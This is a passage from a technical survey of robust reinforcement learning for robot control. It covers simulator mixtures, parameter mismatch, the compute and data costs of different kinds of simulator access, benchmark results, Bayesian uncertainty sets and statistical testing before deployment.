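The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the generating kernels. The weights can vary by state but do not depend on the learner's current action, so the best policy may have to randomise. The user can restrict the weights, for instance to keep the mixture near a nominal one.

The learner doesn't know the generating kernels, but must be able to sample from all of them along a single run. At each step, the program picks a simulator k according to the adversary's current weights, and simulator k produces the next state from the current state and action. The next step may use a different simulator, so each simulator must be able to continue from a state that another one produced. Ordinary interactive access to each one separately is therefore not enough. The method doesn't need several draws from one state or returns to earlier states. With an adjustable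 simulator, the program must be able to change the parameters at every step.

To evaluate a policy, the method repeats two steps:

1. With the adversary's weights fixed, it runs the simulators as described and uses temporal-difference learning to estimate Q(s, a, k), the value of taking action a in state s when simulator k produces the next state. The estimate is a weighted sum of features that the user has chosen.
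2. It gives more weight to simulators with low estimated values, using all the estimates so far. If the weights are unrestricted, each is proportional to exp(−c), where c is a weighted sum of the simulator's past estimates. This update is called dual averaging.

The program computes the adversary's weights only in the states it visits, so memory doesn't grow with the number of states. To improve the policy, it solves a small matrix game at each state, in which the learner chooses an action and the adversary chooses a simulator. It then evaluates the new policy in the same way.

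Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the evaluation error is at most ε after on the order of

B² log K / ((1 − γ)² μ² ν² ε²)

samples, up to logarithms and a small extra term. Here B is a bound on the estimated values plus 1/(1 − γ), μ measures how distinct the features are, and ν is a constant in the step size. The number of states does not appear, and 1/ε² is the best possible rate. The proof requires every run to forget its starting point at a geometric rate, whatever the policy and the adversary's weights. Earlier methods for continuous states needed a small uncertainty set or a low discount factor. One of them required that no kernel in the set make a next state more than 1/γ times as likely as the nominal kernel does, which is only 1.01 times at γ = 0.99.

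The constants are very large. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, B is at least 100, μ is at most 0.01 and ν is below 0.00125, so the formula gives at least 6 × 10¹⁷ samples for evaluating one policy. Finding a policy takes many evaluations at a much smaller error. The theorem for that case gives a bound of the same form, but it appears to omit a resulting factor of D⁵/(1 − γ)⁵, where D is at least 1 and measures how unevenly policies can visit the states. The missing factor is at least 10¹⁰ here. The theorem also covers only errors above 128 D²/(1 − γ)³ times the error of the best fit with the chosen features. Even if that fit were accurate to one millionth, the theorem would cover only errors above 128, and no return exceeds 100.

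A mixture of two simulators is also different from a simulator with intermediate parameters. Suppose a robot's foot slides 6 cm at a friction of 0.2, 4 cm at 0.4 and 2 cm at 0.6. An equal mixture of the simulators at 0.2 and 0.6 gives slides of 6 cm or 2 cm at random, never 4 cm. If the robot can balance after a slide of 2 or 6 cm but falls after one of 4 cm, training on the mixture doesn't protect the policy at a friction of 0.4. Adding more settings narrows the gaps and increases this bound only slightly, because the bound grows with log K. Mixtures are a good fit when the parameter really changes at random from step to step, as with gusts of wind around a drone.

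### Differences that no parameter can express

Every method in this section protects only against changes that some simulator or setting can represent. Suppose a simulated motor moves a tool by k times the command, with k adjustable between 0.5 and 1.5. A policy that always commands the remaining distance to the target at least halves the error at each step for any k in this range. The real motor has k = 1 but ignores commands smaller than 0.1. The real tool therefore stops for good once the error falls below 0.1, although no simulated run gets stuck. The average, the worst fraction, the worst case and the largest regret are all calculated over values of k, so none of them reveals the problem.

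Fitting the parameter to real data can make the policy worse. If the engineer tests the motor with commands of 0.05, the tool doesn't move, so the best match in the range is k = 0.5. A policy designed for k = 0.5 doubles every command. On the real motor, it turns an error of 0.3 into −0.3, then back into 0.3, and never settles.

In 2024 safety tests by Queeney and colleagues, varying the wrong parameter gave only about a sixth of the safety gain from varying the right one. But varied training sometimes helps with a disturbance it didn't include. Xu and colleagues trained Hopper and Walker policies on seven varied parameters, then added noise to the velocity readings. Policies trained with their method, ADP, performed best on both. With noise in the actions, ADP's policies did best on Walker, while on Hopper they beat the two robust baselines and were more consistent than uniform randomization.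 All the methods compared varied the dynamics or applied forces, so the results don't show how much variation itself contributed.

An engineer who suspects a missing effect can add a parameter for it, such as the smallest command that the motor responds to. An uncertainty set around each simulator may help with effects nobody has thought of. The real motor's next position differs by less than 0.1 from the one simulated at k = 1, so an optimal transport ball that allows every position to shift by 0.1 contains the real kernel, even if the engineer doesn't know that some motors don't respond to small commands. The same ball also contains a motor that drifts by 0.1 at every step, and guarding against that too reduces the policy's performance somewhat.

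## What each kind of access costs in training and deployment

A larger uncertainty set lowers performance in deployment. The access that a method needs also requires simulator calls, memory, hours of computation and engineers' time, and it sometimes results in broken equipment. In the next table, S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

| Access | Environment samples | Memory | Computation per update | Engineering work | Danger during data collection | Strength of guarantee |
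|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kernel | None | Up to S²A probabilities | A worst-case calculation for every state and action | Writing down every probability | None | Exact robust value |
| Generative model | Many for every state and action | S²A entries for a stored kernel, SA for a Q-table | As above with a stored kernel, small batches with a Q-table | A simulator that accepts any valid state | None in simulation | Near-optimal with high probability |
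| Local simulator, several draws per step | Several per step | One saved state, plus the learner's own data | Ordinary training, plus a value estimate for each draw | Saving, restoring and reseeding | None in simulation | Proof for an exact version only |
| One trajectory | One per step | A few numbers per state and action | Small | Little | Failures of the exploratory policy | Near-optimal if the run keeps returning to every state and action |
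| Interactive access, robust exploration | One per step | Counts of transitions | A new plan before each episode | Little | Failures during exploration | Near-optimal under extra assumptions, such as a worst state worth nothing |
| Interactive access, virtual transitions | One per step | Recorded transitions | Extra value estimates for each record | Choosing plausible shifts | Failures during exploration | Proof for idealised updates only |
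| Fixed dataset | None new | The log | Fitting a value function and its worst case | Finding or recording a log with good coverage | None new | Near-optimal if the log covers the right states |
| Intervention access | One per step, for both policy and adversary | Two or more policies | Ordinary training for each | A way to apply forces or change commands | Highest, because the adversary looks for failures | Usually none for neural networks |
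| Adjustable simulator | One per step, spread over many settings | As in ordinary training | As in ordinary training | Building the parameters and choosing their ranges | None in simulation | Usually none for the worst case |

The guarantees in the upper rows come from theorems about small tabular problems or idealised learners, so their sample bounds are a poor guide to how long a neural network needs to train. Engineering work is even harder to quantify. Adding a parameter for a motor's smallest usable command means measuring motors and rewriting part of a simulator. RAMU's virtual transitions, by contrast, require what Queeney and Benosman call a minor change to how an existing algorithm calculates its targets.

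### Samples and elapsed time

Chen and colleagues timed two standard algorithms on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body, using the same type of graphics processor. PPO took 0.8 hours for two million steps, while SAC took 1.6 hours for one million. SAC was probably slower because it adjusts its networks after every step, about a million times in all. PPO makes 320 adjustments for every 2,048 steps it collects, then discards the data, for a total of about 310,000 adjustments. SAC's networks were also larger.

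Parallel simulation reduces the time needed to collect a given number of samples. The same researchers trained a policy for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, by running 4,096 simulated copies at once. In each of 1,500 cycles, every copy took 24 steps and the program then updated the policy, for a total of 147 million steps. At the robot's 50 commands per second, that is 34 days of experience, but each copy went through only 12 minutes of it. A single physical robot would need 34 days, not counting repairs.

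Even with extra copies, the 1,500 policy updates have to happen one after another, and an adversary adds a second series of updates that alternates with the first. Chen and colleagues gave every method on this task the same number of steps, so the method with a learned adversary spent half its steps on the adversary and had only 750 rounds to train its policy.

Equal step totals can also leave out some of the computation. SPiDR, a safe learning method in the same comparison, trains under varied dynamics and adds a penalty where different models predict different next states. It uses eight auxiliary models per environment, and their predictions don't seem to count towards the 147 million steps.

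### A cart-pole with four uncertain parameters

Suppose an engineer wants to balance a pole on a cart without knowing the exact cart mass, pole mass, pole length or gravity. An ordinary training run takes one million steps. The figures in the next table are illustrative and calculated from assumed timings. Training the networks takes 5 milliseconds per step, and evaluating virtual next states adds 1 millisecond. The fast simulator takes 0.1 milliseconds to produce a next state, and the slow one takes 100 milliseconds. All the work runs on one machine, one step at a time.

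| Method | Simulator calls | Time, fast simulator | Time, slow simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 million | 85 minutes | 29 hours |
| Five next-state draws per step | 5 million | 92 minutes | 140 hours |
| Four separate randomized runs | 4 million | 340 minutes | 117 hours |
| Equal policy and adversary phases | 2 million | 170 minutes | 58 hours |
| Virtual transitions | 1 million | 102 minutes | 29 hours |

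Making five draws per step uses the most simulator calls. It is still the fastest robust method with the fast simulator, but it takes the longest with the slow one. Virtual transitions add no simulator calls but require more network computation. If each update uses 256 records with five virtual next states each, the networks evaluate 1,280 next states instead of 256.

Using more machines changes the order of the methods again. The four randomized runs are independent, so four machines could finish them in 85 minutes or 29 hours. The method that draws five next states would also take about 29 hours if five copies of the slow simulator drew them at the same time. The policy and adversary phases must run one after the other, but each phase can collect its own episodes in parallel.

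Even with the times worked out, the methods can't be ranked by these totals, because the policies they produce aren't equivalent. The four randomized runs produce four policies, each trained for errors in one parameter, and the engineer would have to know which parameter was wrong to choose among them. A single run of one million steps could vary all four parameters, but even five values per parameter give 625 combinations, and if episodes last 500 steps, each combination comes up about three times. Training against the adversary may prepare the policy for pushes that have little to do with a longer pole.

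The table is also based on the assumption that one million steps are enough for every method. A harsher training environment may slow learning, or an adversary may make it unstable. A fair comparison would measure the resources each method uses to reach a given score on the same unseen tests. On a physical cart, fewer methods are possible, since nobody can restore the same moving state five times or change gravity at will.

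Wang and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind for EWoK, which draws several next states and keeps one, in a paper last revised in February 2024. They trained Double DQN on a simulated cart-pole for 50,000 steps. EWoK drew 15 next states per step, or 750,000 in all, and took about five minutes, while the ordinary algorithm took about four. They also trained a separate randomized agent for each of the four parameters. If each of these took as long as the ordinary algorithm, the four together used 200,000 next states and 16 minutes. EWoK would then have drawn almost four times as many next states in less than a third of the computing time. It also scored better under changed parameters.

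### The RobustRLlib benchmark

The broadest comparison so far is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It contains 6 standard algorithms, 15 robust ones and 2 that are both robust and safe, counting versions built on different base algorithms separately. The tests cover 273 perturbation settings. Most of the evidence comes from running 20 of the algorithms on 220 of these settings, half of them for online methods and half for offline ones. The tasks include walking, moving objects, navigating a maze and driving.

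The researchers trained each method five times on each task, froze the policies, and ran each one for 20 episodes per setting. They scaled the scores so that 0 is usually the return of a random policy and 100 that of a strong reference policy. They sorted the perturbations into four levels of severity. On the walking tasks, for example, gravity, body shape and motor strength differ from normal by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the harshest.

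Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest perturbation level and 5.1 points higher at the harshest. Both groups' scores fell as the perturbations grew. Part of the robust methods' advantage comes from their underlying algorithms. The offline methods that use generative models scored 9.8 points above the average of all standard algorithms, but only 2.5 points above IQL, the algorithm they build on. The next table therefore compares each method with its own base algorithm and omits methods without a matching one.

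| Methods | Access in training | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization and RARL | Varied parameters or outside forces | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Three online methods that alter observations or recorded data | Interactive access, nominal dynamics | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Offline training against altered observations (one method) | Fixed dataset | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Three offline methods with learned generative models | Fixed dataset | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |
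| Offline rewriting of recorded data (one method) | Fixed dataset | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

Online methods gained more than offline ones, although some of the intervals overlap. The benchmark gives little evidence that changing the simulator's dynamics is better than training with the nominal dynamics, since the gains of 6.6 and 5.5 points are well within each other's intervals.

Differences in training budget make even this comparison uncertain. SAC and the methods built on it trained for one million steps, and PPO and RARL for two million. ATLA and ATLA-SA, which train a policy against an adversary that alters its observations, trained for their original budget of about five million. Their gain over PPO therefore includes the effect of 2.5 times as much experience. On most tasks, ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which the PPO baseline lacks, so it may be able to infer what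 has changed and adapt.

The choice of tests favours domain randomization on the walking tasks. Its agents trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%, and the main tests change only those three parameters, though the harsher levels go beyond the training range. Separate tests on Hopper, a one-legged robot, are more informative because they include delayed motor commands, which the randomized SAC agent had never trained with. It still did best under those delays.

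The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. ATLA-SA, which was built to resist false observations, also led when the tests altered the agent's actions. When several changes were applied at once, the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, both fell below half of their nominal scores. In the walking task, a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) was enough on its own to cut the score by about two thirds.

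A smaller set of tests measured safety as well as performance. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, SPiDR and domain randomization both succeeded 99.6% of the time under conditions outside the training ranges. SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, and domain randomization in none. This difference comes from their objectives rather than their access, since both trained on varied dynamics but only SPiDR's objective included the joint limit.

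None of the methods in RobustRLlib draws several next states from the nominal kernel for the same state and action, as EWoK does, or plans with a generative model. Its results therefore do not show whether those kinds of access are worth what they require in training and deployment.

### Running the finished policy

A fixed policy needs no simulator once training ends. In RobustRLlib, the PPO policy for Hopper is a network with about 5,000 weights, and choosing an action takes one pass through it. A robust policy of the same size runs just as fast, whatever access its training required. Planning at deployment, as in the method of Herremans and colleagues, is much slower.

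The main disadvantage of a robust policy in deployment is that it can earn less reward than an ordinary policy when the environment has not changed, as happened with EWoK on the running task. Even an exactly optimal robust policy can at best match the return of the best nominal policy in the nominal environment. Robust training sometimes improves nominal scores in experiments, probably because ordinary training had failed to find the best nominal policy and the disturbances helped the learner find a better one.

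Under total variation, we can put a ceiling on the loss. Let D be the gap in value between the best and worst states under the best nominal policy. Moving at most rho of the probability at each step can lower that policy's return by no more than

γ × rho × D / (1 − γ).

The optimal robust policy has at least as high a robust value as the best nominal policy, and its nominal return is at least its own robust value. The nominal return it loses relative to the best nominal policy therefore cannot exceed the gap between that policy's nominal return and its robust value. With γ = 0.99 and D = 10, this gap is at most about 1 at rho = 0.001 and about 10 at rho = 0.01. The actual loss may be much smaller.

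Whether a robust policy is worth its lower return in the nominal environment depends on how often conditions change. Suppose an ordinary policy has a return of 100 in the nominal environment and 40 in a changed one, while a robust policy has returns of 90 and 75. The robust policy has the higher average if the changed environment occurs more than about 22% of the time. If a return of 40 means a broken robot, an engineer may prefer the robust policy even if changes are rare.

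### Setting the radius from deployment data

Drawing more samples from the nominal environment is not enough to find the right radius, because those samples contain information only about the simulator. Data from the deployment environment can help to set it.

Suppose a simulated robot slips on 10% of its steps, but the real one slips on 6 of its first 30. If we assume that steps are independent and that every slip rate was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that the real rate is below about 0.35. The simulator's rate is 0.10, so a total variation ball of radius 0.25 around the simulator contains the real distribution with about 95% probability. A set built this way is called a Bayesian uncertainty set or Bayesian ambiguity set.

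After 60 slips in 300 steps, the radius falls to 0.14. With more data it levels off at 0.10, because the simulator is wrong by that much. An engineer who recentres the set on the estimated rate of 0.20 needs a radius of only about 0.05 after 300 steps. Recentring is often the better use of the data, since it corrects the known error and limits the pessimism to what is still unknown.

A full problem needs a ball for every state and action. For 95% confidence in 10,000 balls at once, the simplest method allows each one only a 1 in 200,000 chance of being wrong, which makes them all larger. Petrik and Russel, who developed Bayesian sets for robust Markov decision processes in 2019, showed that a set can keep its performance guarantee even if it is not highly likely to contain the true kernel, so it can be smaller. But the data contain no information about actions the real robot has never tried,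 so the radius for those actions depends entirely on the engineer's initial assumptions.

For an adjustable simulator, deployment data can set the distribution of parameters instead of a radius. EPOpt does this with Bayes' rule. SimOpt, which Chebotar and coauthors introduced in 2018, compares whole runs:

1. It trains a policy in simulation, drawing parameters from the current distribution.
2. It runs the policy a few times on the real robot and records the observations.
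3. It runs the same policy in simulators with different settings and measures how far each simulated run departs from the real one.
4. It shifts the distribution towards the settings with the closest match, limits the size of the shift, and returns to the first step.

Suppose the simulated pole lengths are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, and the mismatches with the real robot are 9, 4 and 1. If the weights are exp(−mismatch/5), the average length moves from 0.50 to about 0.55, so the next round can try longer poles. The limit on the shift keeps the program from moving to settings far from any it has simulated.

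SimOpt needs only recorded observations and a simulator that can run the same policy, not a formula for the probability of each observation. Its weakness is that different simulator settings can produce the same run. For example, a cart that speeds up too slowly may be heavy or have a weak motor, but a gust of wind will move a heavy cart less than a light one with a weak motor. Engineers can tell which explanation is true by weighing the cart or pushing it with the motor off.

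Fitting one robot closely also gives an engineer little information about how robots differ from each other. If the engineer measures one parameter on ten robots and trains over the range from the lowest to the highest value, an eleventh robot from the same production line has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside that range. To reduce the chance to 5%, the engineer would have to measure 39 robots or justify a wider range some other way. The measurements also go out of date as parts wear.

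### Testing before deployment

An engineer who uses the same perturbations to choose rho and to test the policy will overestimate how robust the policy is. For the cart-pole, the engineer could choose rho by varying the pole's length and mass, then test the finished policy by varying the cart's mass and gravity and by delaying commands. If the engineer changes rho because of the results, those tests are no longer held out, and the next policy needs new ones.

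Holding out extreme values of a parameter is an easier test than holding out the whole parameter. Chen and colleagues used the easier test for the humanoid robot. They randomized friction between 0.2 and 1.1 and delays between 20 and 60 milliseconds during training, and the tests included friction of 0.1 and a delay of 80 milliseconds. In the 2023 safety tests by Queeney and Benosman, domain randomization barely helped when it varied the wrong parameter, so a policy that passes only the easier test may fail when something unexpected changes.

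Real measurements can show which perturbations to include. Chen and colleagues also tested a controller that takes camera images and written instructions and moves two robot arms. They found a delay of 83 milliseconds in the real robot's records and used it as the second of four test levels, so the tests covered both milder and harsher delays. At the harshest levels, the controller kept 95% of its nominal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the images were blurred, so tests limited to physical parameters would have missed its main weakness.

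The number of test episodes limits what a good result can prove. If a policy never fails in 20 independent episodes, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 128 episodes without a failure, the upper limit is about 2.3%, and it takes 299 to show that the rate is below 1%. These figures apply to one policy under one set of conditions. An average over many conditions can look good even if the policy always fails in one of them, so the engineer should also look at the worst result. Repeating a test with new random seeds would show whether a low score in a single condition was bad luck.

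Simulated tests share whatever errors the simulators have in common, so the last tests must be on the real machine. Operators can start at low speed, with a tether or a soft floor, and widen the conditions as results come in. They can also keep checking the uncertainty set after deployment. If the simulator's slip rate is 10% and rho is 0.2, no kernel in the set has a slip rate above 30%. If the floor is in the set, the probability of 12 or more slips in 20 steps is therefore at most about 0.5%, so that many slips would be good evidence that the floor is outside it. An operator who checks every block of 20 steps should still expect some false alarms, up to about one in 4,000 steps if the real slip rate is 30%.
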